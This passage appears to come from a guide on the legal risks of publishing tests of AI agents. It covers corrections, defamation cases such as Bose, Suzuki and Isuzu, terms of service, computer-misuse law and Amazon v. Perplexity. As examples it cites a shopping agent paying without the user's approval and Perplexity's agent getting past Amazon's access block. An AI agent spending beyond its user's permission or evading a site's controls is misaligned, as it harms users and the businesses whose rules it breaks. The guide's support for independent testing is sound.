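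NewsGuard sued the Federal Trade Commission in February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its opinions. Some advertisers use NewsGuard's ratings to decide which news sites to advertise on, and conservative outlets complain that this deprives them of revenue. The commission had demanded documents from NewsGuard in 2025. It had also approved a merger of two large advertising groups on conditions that, NewsGuard says, stop them from using its ratings. The commission is concerned that competing advertisers may break the law if they agree to boycott publishers. A competition regulator could legitimately pursue such an agreement, but publishing a rating is not the same as organising a boycott.

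A tester can do little to prevent any of this, but can limit the damage. Publishing its funding sources removes one reason to demand them. The tester should also keep the names of confidential sources out of the test records, and arrange legal advice and insurance before sending the letter to the company, because insurers are less willing to offer cover once a dispute has begun.

### When the result turns out to be wrong

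A tester needs a corrections policy before publication, because it is hard to write a good one while a company is demanding a retraction. The right remedy depends on the error.

| What has happened | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Scorers misjudged a few runs, but the finding stands | The old and new counts, with the reason for the change |
| The tester used a different version or setting from the one named | The real configuration, and a withdrawal of any claim about the other one |
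| Someone repeats the test and sees no failures | Both results, with the number of runs and the known differences |
| The company has since changed the product | A dated update, which is not a correction |
| The test could not have measured what the article claimed | A withdrawal of the finding, as with Consumer Reports' car seats |

The third case causes the most arguments. Suppose the company repeats the shopping test five times and the agent asks for approval every time. If the true failure rate were 40%, this would still happen about 8% of the time (0.6^5), so the group should report the company's result and stand by its own. But the chance of twenty such runs in a row would be less than 1 in 20,000. If the company gets that result, the group should say publicly that it is investigating the difference, and compare its records with the company's.

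An editor who had no part in the test should decide whether to issue a correction. The correction belongs at the top of the article, and in the headline if the headline was wrong. The original wording should remain available so readers can see what changed. The correction should also go to anyone who repeated the claim, including other newsrooms, and to regulators who received a complaint based on it and supporters who got the campaign email. NBC's anchors read its apology on air, which at least reached people who had seen the crash on television.

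The notice should state which findings are still valid. For example, a group that withdraws its failure rate because it counted the same runs twice can still show its recording of an agent buying a kettle without permission as a genuine example of what the agent once did.

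## When a company sues over a test

Corrections settle many disputes, but some companies sue anyway, sometimes over tests that the testers still defend. General Motors dropped its suit against NBC after a day, but Suzuki's suit against Consumers Union lasted eight years, and no jury decided whether the testers had rigged the test. Both companies sued in the United States, where the law protects testers better than in most countries.

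### What the company has to prove

An American company can bring two kinds of claim over a bad review. A defamation claim protects its reputation, while a product disparagement claim, also called trade libel, compensates it for money lost because of a false statement about its goods. *Suzuki case exposes vulnerability of reviews* (Tannenbaum, 2003) explains that the two claims share many elements. In both, the company has to show that the tester published a false statement of fact and was at fault. For disparagement, it also has to prove a financial loss, such as cancelled orders.

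"The agent paid without asking in 12 of 30 runs" is a statement of fact, because anyone with the recordings can check it, while "We wouldn't give it a bank card" is an opinion. American courts generally protect an opinion if the writer accurately states the facts behind it, since readers can then decide whether they agree. They give less protection to an opinion that implies facts the writer hasn't disclosed. Adding "in our opinion" to "this agent steals" doesn't help much, because whether the agent steals is still a question of fact.

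The degree of fault a company must prove depends on whether it is a public figure. If it is, it has to prove actual malice, meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, actual malice doesn't require ill will, and ill will alone doesn't prove it. A reporter who admires a company can still be liable for printing a count the reporter knows is wrong. The company must prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases.

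Large manufacturers usually count as public figures because they work hard to make their names known (Tannenbaum, 2003, *'Actual malice' and product disparagement*). Google and OpenAI would almost certainly qualify. A start-up with two employees and a little-known shopping agent might not, and in most states it could then win a defamation case by showing that the tester had been careless. When Tannenbaum wrote, the Supreme Court had never directly decided whether disparagement requires actual malice, though most courts had assumed that it does. So a small newsroom shouldn't assume that it can lose a lawsuit only if it lied deliberately.

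### A violin ten feet wide

In May 1970 Consumer Reports reviewed 24 loudspeakers, including the Bose 901, an unusual system that bounced eight-ninths of its sound off the walls. The magazine thought the overall sound was good, but said individual instruments seemed to grow to gigantic proportions and "tended to wander about the room". A violin appeared ten feet wide. Bose asked for a retraction, didn't get one, and sued in 1971.

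*Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of U. S., Inc.* (1981), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, shows how closely a lawsuit can examine a test. The "panelists" who had heard instruments seem to wander when played through a Bose loudspeaker were two Consumers Union engineers, Arnold Seligson and Alan Lefkow. They had listened to records for several hours and written down their impressions. Seligson had designed this part of the test and chosen himself as a panelist. He also held a patent on his own loudspeaker, and Bose had hired a private detective to look into it.

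Most of Bose's complaints failed. According to the appeal ruling, *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of U.S., Inc*, the trial court found the word "panel" misleading for two people, but not disparaging. It treated the criticism of the sound quality as an opinion that nobody could prove true or false. That left part of one sentence, which said that the instruments wandered about the room. The trial judge found that they had wandered along the wall between the speakers. Seligson testified that he had meant "along the wall". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc*, the judge found this "impossible to believe" and concluded that Consumers Union had published the sentence with actual malice.

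The appeals court reversed that decision, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the reversal by six votes to three in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984). The Court explained that proving a statement false is very different from proving actual malice. Seligson's unconvincing explanation in court did not show that he had noticed the mistake when the magazine published it. He had heard something strange and described it badly. The Court also told appeals judges to examine the evidence of actual malice for themselves instead of deferring to the trial judge.

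The ruling protects a tester who writes that an agent "emptied" a shopping basket when it removed four of five items, unless the tester knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. But Consumers Union spent 13 years in litigation to get that protection. The wording "along the wall" would have been just as useful to someone choosing a loudspeaker, and would have left Bose with almost nothing to sue over.

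### Suzuki's evidence of rigging

Suzuki sued Consumers Union in April 1996. In May 2000, Judge Alicemarie Stotler of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the case by summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no reasonable jury could find for the other side. In her *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Stotler wrote that the case depended on whether Consumers Union had knowingly or recklessly published something false, not on whether the Samurai was stable or even whether the test was sound.

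Stotler considered the ten facts that Suzuki thought most damaging. One was that a former Consumers Union test driver had bought a Samurai for personal use, which seems a weak point. A more awkward one was Suzuki's claim that Irwin Landau, the editor, had drafted the "Not Acceptable" verdict before the other vehicles had finished their runs on the new course, and that the draft praised one of those vehicles. Stotler decided that none of this amounted to actual malice. A consumer organisation may suspect a product before testing it, make the test harder when a problem appears, and disagree with the government about methods.

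The Ninth Circuit revived the case in June 2002 by two votes to one, and amended its opinion in May 2003. Because there had been no trial, the judges had to draw reasonable inferences in Suzuki's favour. Judge Wallace Tashima thought the evidence could plausibly show either that Consumers Union had acted in good faith as a sceptical watchdog or that it had rigged the test to make money. A jury could reach the second conclusion, so the case needed a trial.

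The table gives Suzuki's main evidence with the replies, which come from Consumers Union or from judges who took its side.

| Evidence | Suzuki's reading | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| A former employee's testimony that Landau offered to find someone to roll the car | The editor had decided on the result | Consumers Union disputed the testimony, and said nobody had told the testers to skew the results |
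| Cheering and congratulations on tape | The staff wanted the car to tip | They had also cheered runs in which it didn't tip |
| A new course after 37 clean runs by the regular drivers | The testers changed the test until the car failed | They were reproducing a turn that had just tipped the car, and the article said so |
| A new headquarters costing about $30 million | Consumers Union needed a sensational story | The press conference had reduced sales of the magazine |
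| No answer to the criticism that drivers influenced the results | Consumers Union avoided finding out that it was wrong | The article had disclosed that people drove the cars |

Consumers Union's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2003) makes a good reply about the cheering, that a cheer on a tape proves very little if the same people cheered when nothing happened. But the Ninth Circuit relied on the combination of the remarks, the timing of the new course, the repeated runs until the car tipped, and the money, not on cheering alone.

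The unanswered criticism, which NHTSA had made in 1988, was a separate ground for a trial. The court thought that Consumers Union's detailed reply to the agency's other points counted against bad faith. But it said a jury could infer that Consumers Union had avoided the subject of drivers because it knew what it would find. That seems harsh to me, since an organisation can fail to answer a criticism for many innocent reasons. Still, a tester can easily avoid the problem by answering every serious objection to the method in writing, even if only to admit that the objection is right.

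Judge Susan Graber agreed that there should be a trial, but over only two of the dozens of statements Suzuki had challenged, both from 1996. One was in a background paper, which said that Consumers Union had developed the new course "because" it had discovered the Samurai's tendency to roll over. Graber thought a jury could find that it had developed the course to create that tendency. The other was a caption in the magazine's 60th-anniversary issue, which said the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns". Graber wrote that a jury might decide the testers had needed to coax it into rolling over.

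### The dissents and the settlement

Judge Warren Ferguson, who dissented from the panel's decision, thought the remarks showed at most that the staff were biased against the car. Bias alone isn't actual malice, and Consumers Union had openly reported changing the course. Ferguson warned that any flaw in a consumer group's test could now become grounds for a lawsuit.

Consumers Union asked the full court to rehear the case. The court refused by 13 votes to 11, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Supreme Court denies review of Suzuki v. Consumers Union* (2003). The 1988 article, about 6,500 words long, told readers that the Samurai had done well on the usual course, that the testers had then made the course more demanding, and that the car had tipped. Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for the 11 dissenters, couldn't see how anyone could call such a candid review malicious.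 He argued that even a rating based on a Ouija board would have legal protection if the magazine admitted using one. NHTSA had later considered adopting the Consumers Union manoeuvre for its own rollover ratings, though it chose different tests.

I find Kozinski persuasive about the 1988 article, with one reservation. The passages he quotes don't give the number of runs, so a reader would learn that the testers had changed the course, but not that the Samurai had then got through it 14 times before it first tipped. His argument about the 1996 caption is weaker. He thought readers would understand "easily" in light of the original article, but few of them probably had an eight-year-old magazine on hand.

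Kozinski also worried about legal costs. According to a press report cited in his dissent, Consumers Union had spent over $10 million by September 1999 on the Suzuki case and a similar one brought by Isuzu, and the two carmakers had spent over $25 million. Consumers Union's lawyer told Tannenbaum that the Suzuki case alone had cost it between $5 million and $6 million by 2003, and there had been no trial. Costs like these would bankrupt most groups that test AI agents long before a trial, even if they had done nothing wrong.

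In November 2003 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case, and Suzuki and Consumers Union settled in July 2004. *Consumer Reports and Suzuki settle defamation suit* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2004) reports that neither side paid the other or admitted fault. Consumers Union retracted nothing, but both sides issued a statement saying that readers might have misunderstood the word "easily" and that Consumers Union had never meant that the Samurai rolled over easily in routine driving. Just Auto, citing the Associated Press, reports that they still disagreed about whether the test was valid.

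The case did not settle whether Consumers Union rigged the test. The Ninth Circuit had to read the disputed evidence in Suzuki's favour, and no jury ever heard it. The appeal ruling remains, and under it a company with similar evidence can get its case to a jury in the western states that the court covers.

### The Isuzu verdict

A jury did decide the similar case over the Isuzu Trooper, which Consumers Union had rated "Not Acceptable" in 1996. Consumers Union said two of the Trooper's wheels had left the ground in 75 of 192 runs. At the trial, its lawyers pointed out that of the 89 vehicles tested on the short course, only the Samurai and the Trooper had tipped severely enough to earn that rating, according to The Auto Channel (2000). Isuzu asked for $242 million, saying the testers had made the Trooper tip on purpose.

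In April 2000, after a two-month trial, the jury found that 8 of the 17 statements Isuzu had challenged were false. It found reckless disregard for the truth in only one of the eight and awarded no money, according to CBS News' *Jury Clears Consumer Reports*. The foreman said that eight of the ten jurors had wanted to give Isuzu as much as $25 million, but couldn't find clear and convincing evidence that Consumers Union had set out to "trash" the Trooper. His explanation doesn't quite account for the verdict, because the law requires knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding the truth, not intent to harm, and the jury had found recklessness in one statement. Perhaps the jurors thought that statement hadn't reduced Isuzu's sales.

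Both sides claimed victory. Isuzu's announcement, which The Auto Channel reprinted as *Jury Finds CU Made False Statements* (2000), emphasised the jury's unanimous finding that the testers had driven the Trooper differently from the other vehicles. That is a serious criticism of a comparative test, and 192 runs don't resolve it, because extra runs give a more precise figure for how often a car tips when driven that way but can't show that the other vehicles were driven the same way. A newsroom that pushes one AI agent harder than the others has the same problem, although it can at least publish its prompts.

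The verdict shows how the actual malice rule works in practice. The jury found nearly half the disputed statements false, but Consumers Union paid Isuzu nothing. It still had to pay for the trial, and Isuzu could tell customers that a jury had found some of the magazine's statements false.

### Repeating an old result

Suzuki didn't sue when the article came out in 1988, and by 1996 it was much too late, since California allows only a year or two for such claims. But Consumers Union had mentioned the rating at least 24 times in the meantime, and each mention could give Suzuki a new claim. The anniversary issue came out in January 1996, and Suzuki sued in April.

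Repeating a claim also adds a risk, because a court asks what the publisher knew by then. In early 1988 Consumers Union had not yet heard NHTSA's criticism of its test. By 1996 it knew of that criticism, similar criticism from Britain's Department of Transport, and a 1992 finding by an insurance institute that the Samurai rolled over less often than many other sport-utility vehicles. It had also gathered support, including a British consumer organisation's finding that the Samurai tended to roll over and a lawsuit by seven states over Suzuki's advertising. That support helped its defence, but the caption mentioned neither the support nor the criticism.

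AI results go out of date much faster. The shopping agent paid without asking in 12 of 30 runs in October, but in none of 30 in November, after the company had changed it. Suppose that the following spring, a fundraiser for the consumer group who has seen only the October headline writes to supporters that the agent "spends your money without permission". That is probably no longer true, and the group would find it very hard to claim that it didn't know, because its files contain the company's letter about the change and the results of its own 30 clean runs.

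The remedy is to keep a short file for each published finding, with the approved wording, the test date, the model name, the company's objections and the results of any later tests. Anyone who writes a caption, an annual report or a fundraising email copies the approved wording and checks the file for anything new. If the group can't afford to test the agent again, it can date the finding ("in October 2026") and use the past tense. In the United States, leaving an old article online unchanged doesn't usually restart the time limit for suing, but a new campaign based on the article can.

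### Tesla against Top Gear

English libel law has no actual malice rule to protect testers. A publisher who relies on the truth of a statement has to prove it, which is a good reason to keep recordings. However, since 2014 a company has had to show that the statement caused it serious financial loss or is likely to. Publishers also have a defence if they reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest, and sending the company a fair letter beforehand helps support that defence. In a separate claim for malicious falsehood, which resembles American product disparagement, the company has to prove both falsity and malice.

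Tesla brought both kinds of claim against the BBC in 2011 over a 2008 test by the car programme *Top Gear*, which drove two Tesla Roadsters hard round its track. The presenter, Jeremy Clarkson, said Tesla promised 200 miles, but the programme had worked out that the car would run out of charge after 55 miles there. The film showed people pushing a Roadster into a hangar. Tesla said neither car had run out of charge and the programme had written its script before the drive. The BBC said the scene showed what would happen if the battery did run out.

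The courts threw out both claims before trial, and the Court of Appeal upheld this in 2013. On the libel claim, the judge thought viewers would understand that a car has a shorter range when raced round a track than when driven on ordinary roads. The falsehood claim failed because Tesla couldn't show that the disputed statements, rather than the rest of the programme, were likely to have cost it money. The courts didn't approve the hangar scene in either decision. A film of people pushing a car whose battery still has charge will mislead many viewers, and a caption saying "reconstruction" would have prevented this.

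The words "on our track" probably helped the BBC more than anything else in the script, because they tied the 55-mile figure to the conditions of the test. A tester can limit a claim about an AI agent in the same way by writing "in our 30 runs".

### What German courts expect of a tester

German courts look more directly at the quality of the test. In a 1975 case about ski bindings, the Federal Court of Justice held that a product test has to be neutral, competent and objective. A test counts as objective if the tester made an honest effort to get the result right, even if the result is imperfect. Within those limits, testers have wide freedom to choose their methods and weigh the results, provided their choices are defensible. When the plaintiff is a public figure, American courts mainly consider what the tester knew or suspected, so an honest but incompetent tester is safer there than in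 Germany.

Stiftung Warentest usually wins such cases, but it lost one over Ritter Sport's hazelnut chocolate. In 2013 it gave the chocolate its worst grade, claiming that a flavouring listed as natural was artificial. The laboratory had found the flavouring in the chocolate, but its presence didn't show how it had been made. Courts in Munich stopped the foundation from repeating the claim. Testers of AI agents can make the same mistake when they turn an observation into a claim about its hidden cause. A recording can show that an agent recommended its maker's own products in 18 of 20 runs, but not that the company told it to.

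The foundation suffered a more expensive defeat in March 2025, when a regional court in Frankfurt held it liable in principle for damages over a test of smoke detectors. It had failed a detector made by Pyrexx, relying on an outside laboratory, and the court found that the laboratory had not tested the detector properly. Pyrexx sought several million euros. The foundation said it would appeal, so the ruling may not be final. But the case is a warning to any newsroom that pays a consultant to run its AI test without checking how the consultant did it. Consumer Reports made that mistake with its test of car seats, though it withdrew the results within weeks.

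### Ending a weak lawsuit early

Critics call a lawsuit a SLAPP, short for "strategic lawsuit against public participation", if its real purpose is to silence someone. The company doesn't need to win, because the cost of defending the case may make a small group give up. Most American states now have anti-SLAPP laws, which let a defendant ask a court to throw out such a case early.

Under California's law, the defendant first has to show that the lawsuit concerns speech on a public issue, and a published safety test normally qualifies. The company then has to present evidence that it has a reasonable chance of winning. In the meantime, the court usually stops the company from demanding documents. If the company fails, it has to pay the defendant's legal costs, so a lawyer may agree to defend a charity that has no money.

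Some states have no anti-SLAPP law, and others protect only a few kinds of speech. There is no federal version, and federal courts disagree about how far to apply the state laws. A company that operates nationwide can often choose a court where the defendant will get less protection. California's law also excludes many statements that a business makes about a competitor's product to sell its own, so a browser company that publishes tests of a rival's agent may not get the protection a newspaper would. And an anti-SLAPP law won't protect a tester if the company has real evidence against them. Suzuki's tapes might well have been enough to get its suit past the second step.

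The European Union adopted a directive against such lawsuits in 2024 and gave its members until May 2026 to put it into national law. The directive covers only cross-border cases, though many disputes with American AI companies would qualify. Britain has so far legislated only for cases about economic crime, which a test of a shopping agent wouldn't normally involve.

No AI company seems to have sued a newsroom or campaign group for defamation or disparagement over a published test of how its model or agent behaved. Companies have instead complained to the press that such tests were manufactured, out of date or unrepresentative. The closest case is X's suit against Media Matters, which concerns advertisements next to extremist posts, not the behaviour of an AI product.

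One reason companies haven't yet sued over a test may be that a suit would be risky for them. If a company claims that "the agent pays without permission" is false, the tester's lawyers can ask for its records of how often the agent does so, and those records might show a worse problem than the article did. But a company that is confident of its records has less to fear, so a careless tester could still be sued.

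### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose the consumer group's draft article begins with this sentence about an agent called BuyBot:

"BuyBot ignores its customers and helps itself to their money."

BuyBot made 12 unapproved payments in October and none in November. In all 12 cases, it bought what the tester had requested and sent it to the right address, but the tester had told it to ask before paying. The group has recordings of all 60 runs.

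"Helps itself" is the most dangerous part of the sentence because it implies something close to theft. The recordings show purchases the tester hadn't approved, but no money going to BuyBot. "Ignores" suggests that BuyBot understood the instruction and disregarded it, but it may have lost track of the instruction or misread the checkout page. "Its customers" generalizes to all customers from 30 runs by two testers. As far as the group knows, the present tense has been wrong since November.

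The evidence supports this instead:

"In October, BuyBot paid without asking in 12 of our 30 test purchases, although we had told it to ask first. The company has since changed BuyBot, and in 30 more tests in November it asked every time."

A company would struggle to sue over that wording, because the recordings support every part of it. It is also more alarming than the original, which sounds like an exaggeration. The group can add an opinion, such as "We would still set a low spending limit", because readers now have the facts behind it. For a short headline, "BuyBot paid without permission in 12 of 30 tests in October" is accurate.

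## Terms of service, computer-misuse law and tests that may be illegal

A newsroom may break a contract, or even the law, while gathering evidence for an accurate article. Torney (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, told US senators that assessments by Common Sense Media, the non-profit that rates AI products for children, "technically violate" the terms of service of virtually every major platform it tests. Torney gave four examples, with the wording that applied in October 2025.

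| Company | What its terms forbade | Does that cover an outside test? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing safeguards | Yes, by name |
| Meta | Overriding safety or privacy filters | Yes, if the tester tries to get round a filter; doubtful if the tester only types what a teenager might |
| Character.AI | Misrepresenting one's affiliation, and evading technical measures | Partly, since a false age isn't a false affiliation |
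| Google | "Misleading activities" | Only on a broad reading |

Only OpenAI's terms mention safety testing, and Torney says merely that Google's phrase could be read to cover invented users. But a tester who enters a false birth date probably breaks another rule, because companies usually require accurate details at sign-up. Companies often revise their terms, so a tester should save a dated copy on the day of the first run, in case the company tightens the rules after the article appears.

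A company's terms are a poor guide to how it treats testers. Torney listed OpenAI among the most cooperative companies, along with Google, Anthropic, Snap and Khan Academy's tutor Khanmigo. Meta, Character.AI, TikTok, Perplexity, Replika, Nomi and Stability AI cooperated least. These ratings describe how companies treat Common Sense, which has a partnership with OpenAI, and a hostile newspaper might get less cooperation. Torney also thought platforms might choose not to enforce their terms against a child-safety charity, but he saw a lawsuit or a ban halfway through an assessment as a remaining risk.

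### Why companies write such terms

Companies have a good reason for these terms. A journalist who asks a chatbot for bomb-making instructions for an article types much the same words as someone who wants to build a bomb. If the terms allowed "testing", criminals whose accounts were closed would claim to have been testing. In a post for Columbia University's Knight Institute, even researchers who campaign for change describe the terms as a deterrent against malicious users and say the main challenge is telling those users apart from testers.

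That justifies monitoring for suspicious requests and suspending accounts during an investigation, but it is a weaker argument for banning honest tests altogether. The researchers point out that such bans mostly discourage people who follow rules, while criminals can keep looking for the same faults.

The terms also protect companies from embarrassment. Outsiders can't tell how much that matters to the companies, but a company that cared only about misuse could easily exempt testers who use ordinary accounts, harm no one and report what they find.

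### Closing the account

Anyone who clicks "I agree" has probably made a contract with the company. To win substantial damages for a breach, the company normally has to show what the breach cost it, and 30 runs of a shopping agent use very little computing. The company can close the tester's account far more easily, because it doesn't have to go to court.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have had their accounts suspended without warning, explanation or any chance to appeal. Reid Southen, a film artist and one of the paper's 23 authors, lost access to the image generator Midjourney after showing that it would reproduce scenes from well-known films. The paper also says that fear of suspension leads researchers to choose milder tests, so the most serious faults may get the least attention.

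To prepare for a ban, a newsroom should keep test accounts separate from the ones its staff use for work, and export each transcript as soon as the run ends, since it may lose the history if the company closes the account. If that happens, the reporter shouldn't open another account under an invented name to continue testing, because that would give the company a much better case than the original test did.

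American law gives some protection to what testers publish. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids most standard contract terms that stop customers from posting honest reviews. But it protects only reviews by individuals and doesn't cancel rules about how customers may use the product, so a news organisation shouldn't rely on it.

### Two dollars for Food Lion

The company's biggest loss usually comes from customers who leave after reading the article. Suing over the tester's methods is tempting because the company might recover that loss without having to prove the article false.

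In 1992 an ABC programme accused Food Lion, an American supermarket chain, of selling old meat as fresh. Two ABC reporters had used false résumés to get jobs in its stores, where they filmed with hidden cameras. Food Lion sued for fraud, trespass and breach of the loyalty that employees owe their employer, but not for defamation. In 1997 a jury awarded it more than $5.5 million. The trial judge cut most of that, and in 1999 an appeals court threw out the fraud verdict and left Food Lion with two dollars, one for trespass and one for disloyalty. The court held that a company can't collect damages for the effects of a publication without meeting the standard for defamation, including actual malice.

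X made a similar attempt against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later published *Killer Apps*, after the Center reported on hate speech on the platform. X sued in July 2023, alleging that the Center had breached X's terms by collecting posts with automated tools and had used someone else's login to reach data held by Brandwatch, a firm that analyses social media. The claims included breach of contract and computer fraud, according to Nayar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. X sought millions of dollars for the advertisers it had lost.

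Judge Charles Breyer asked at a hearing how the Center could have broken the rules by reporting on posts that were already public, SHOOTonline reported. In March 2024 he dismissed the case, partly under California's anti-SLAPP law, and concluded that X was trying to punish the Center for its speech. X appealed, and at the hearing on 30 September 2026 one appeals judge questioned its claim for contract damages and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. The court doesn't seem to have ruled yet, and judges who sound sceptical at a hearing sometimes rule the other way.

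Neither case permits testers to deceive, and a company can still recover its losses from the deception itself. Anti-abortion activists set up a fake company and used false driving licences to get into conferences and secretly film Planned Parenthood staff. In 2022 an appeals court upheld damages against them for what Planned Parenthood had spent on investigating the intrusion and improving its security.

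Most chatbot tests involve much milder deception than either of these. They are closer to a 1995 case in which ABC sent people with hidden cameras to eye clinics to pose as patients. The appeals court rejected the clinics' trespass claim and compared the visitors to restaurant critics who hide their identity. A chatbot that anyone can sign up for is more like a clinic open to the public than a supermarket's back room. Typing a false age into a sign-up box is therefore probably a small legal risk in the United States, though the tester may lose the account. Uploading a forged passport to pass an age check is much riskier and could itself be a crime.

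### When breaking the rules counts as hacking

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, or to go beyond the access one has. Companies can also sue under it. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, they have to show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without permission or beyond it, got information that way, and thereby caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating an intrusion can count towards that loss, which makes the threshold easier to meet.

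For years researchers feared that they could be prosecuted for hacking if they broke a website's terms of service. One group wanted to test recruitment sites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers, which the sites' terms forbade. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., held that breaking such terms would not be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That decision doesn't bind other courts.

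The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. This broke department rules, but he was entitled to use the database. The Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not when they use an open part for an improper reason. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether only technical barriers can close the gate or whether a contract can too.

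In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people merely for breaking terms of service, or for good-faith security research. This policy doesn't stop companies from suing, and a later administration can change it.

Under *Van Buren*, a reporter who signs in to an ordinary account and types leading or hostile questions is probably not hacking. Persuading an agent to open another customer's files may well be hacking, because those files are off limits to the reporter's account. If a test might expose another customer's files, the tester should set up that customer's account too, so that both accounts belong to the newsroom.

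A letter telling a tester to stop changes the tester's legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the defendant ran a site that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and Facebook users had willingly given it their passwords. The appeals court still held that the site's continued access after Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). A tester who gets such a letter should pause the tests and call a lawyer.

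Some other countries have stricter computer-misuse laws. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has long lacked a public-interest defence, so British newsrooms have more reason to test only on accounts and systems they control.

### Copyright and the locks on software

American copyright law also forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the government considers exemptions, and in the 2024 round researchers asked for one that would let them study bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) says that the Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported the idea.

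The Librarian of Congress refused the exemption in October 2024 on the advice of the Copyright Office. The office recognised that the research mattered but thought the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over accounts rather than from the ban on breaking digital locks.

This was only a limited defeat for outside testers. Someone who types prompts into their own account is probably not bypassing a digital lock, so the exemption would mainly have helped with more technical work, such as extracting a product's hidden software. An exemption for good-faith security research already exists. Klyman and the other two authors conceded that a new one would still have left researchers open to liability under the computer fraud law. The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027.

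### Amazon against Perplexity

Most chatbot tests involve only the tester and the chatbot's developer, but a test of a shopping agent also involves the shop, which has its own terms of service and never agreed to take part. Amazon's lawsuit over Perplexity's browser Comet is the first major case about what such an agent may do on another company's website.

In August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Perplexity's Comet browser out of customers' accounts. Within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past it, according to Amazon's complaint, as quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon sued that November.

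In its warning letter, Amazon (2025) said it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to make the agent identify itself, to protect customers' trust and data. This is a fair point, because a shop that can't tell an agent from a customer can't easily investigate a purchase that goes wrong. Amazon also has a commercial motive, because it has its own AI shopping assistant and earns money from advertisements that an agent may ignore. It cited outside security tests, including Brave's, as evidence that Comet was unsafe, so it has some reason to want the law to allow independent testing.

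A district court sided with Amazon on 9 March 2026, holding that customers could not authorise the agent if Amazon had refused, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The appeals court suspended the district court's order eight days later. In April, civil-liberties groups warned the appeals court that Amazon's interpretation would discourage public-interest journalism and research, according to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026).

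On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Comet runs on the customer's own computer. It sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to click, but those servers never contact Amazon directly. So the court concluded that the customer was the one accessing Amazon, using Comet as a tool.

That is good for Perplexity but less clearly good for someone testing Comet, because it makes the tester the person who accesses Amazon. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals, and the EFF welcomed the ruling partly for that reason. But the court added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks how this affects users and whether Amazon could bring claims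 against them.

The judges also said they were deciding only what "access" meant for this agent on this website. Some agents use a browser on their maker's servers instead of on the customer's computer, and a court might well treat the maker of such an agent as the party accessing the website.

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit again rejected Amazon's bid to block Perplexity, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. The ruling depended on how Perplexity's system works, so Amazon could reopen the question of whether to block Perplexity if it proves the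 accusation.

That week Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant. People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent broke the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse couldn't see people's passwords.

Contract law may serve Amazon better than hacking law did. The data company hiQ won a ruling in 2022 that collecting public profiles from LinkedIn was probably not hacking, but later that year a court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment against it. Amazon is unlikely to seek a similar judgment against a reporter who bought one item, but it could close the reporter's account. A tester who sees a message like the one about Muse should treat it as a request to stop.

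### Other people's shops, inboxes and money

The safest way to test an agent is to use only things the tester owns or has permission to use. For a shopping agent, that means a new email account, a payment card with a low limit and a mock shop. Each limits the harm if the agent does something unexpected. Most also simplify the tester's legal position. For example, nobody can claim unauthorised access to a website the newsroom built itself.

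The spending limit can affect the result. Suppose the agent has a prepaid card with £50 on it and buys a £38 kettle. Only £12 is left for the next run, so the payment fails and the conditions are no longer the same. The tester should restore the balance to £50 before every run. If the agent buys a kettle in 12 of 30 runs at a real shop, the newsroom will spend £456. It can return the kettles if the shop's normal rules allow, but it should budget for the whole amount and check for subscriptions and free trials that will charge the card later.

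Agents may recognise a mock shop as a test, so a newsroom will often want some runs on a real site. It could ask a small retailer for written permission to send an agent to its live shop at agreed times, so that staff can cancel the orders before anyone packs them. Before agreeing, the retailer should check that the platform hosting its shop also allows agents. If no shop agrees, the newsroom can buy a few items from a shop whose terms permit agents.

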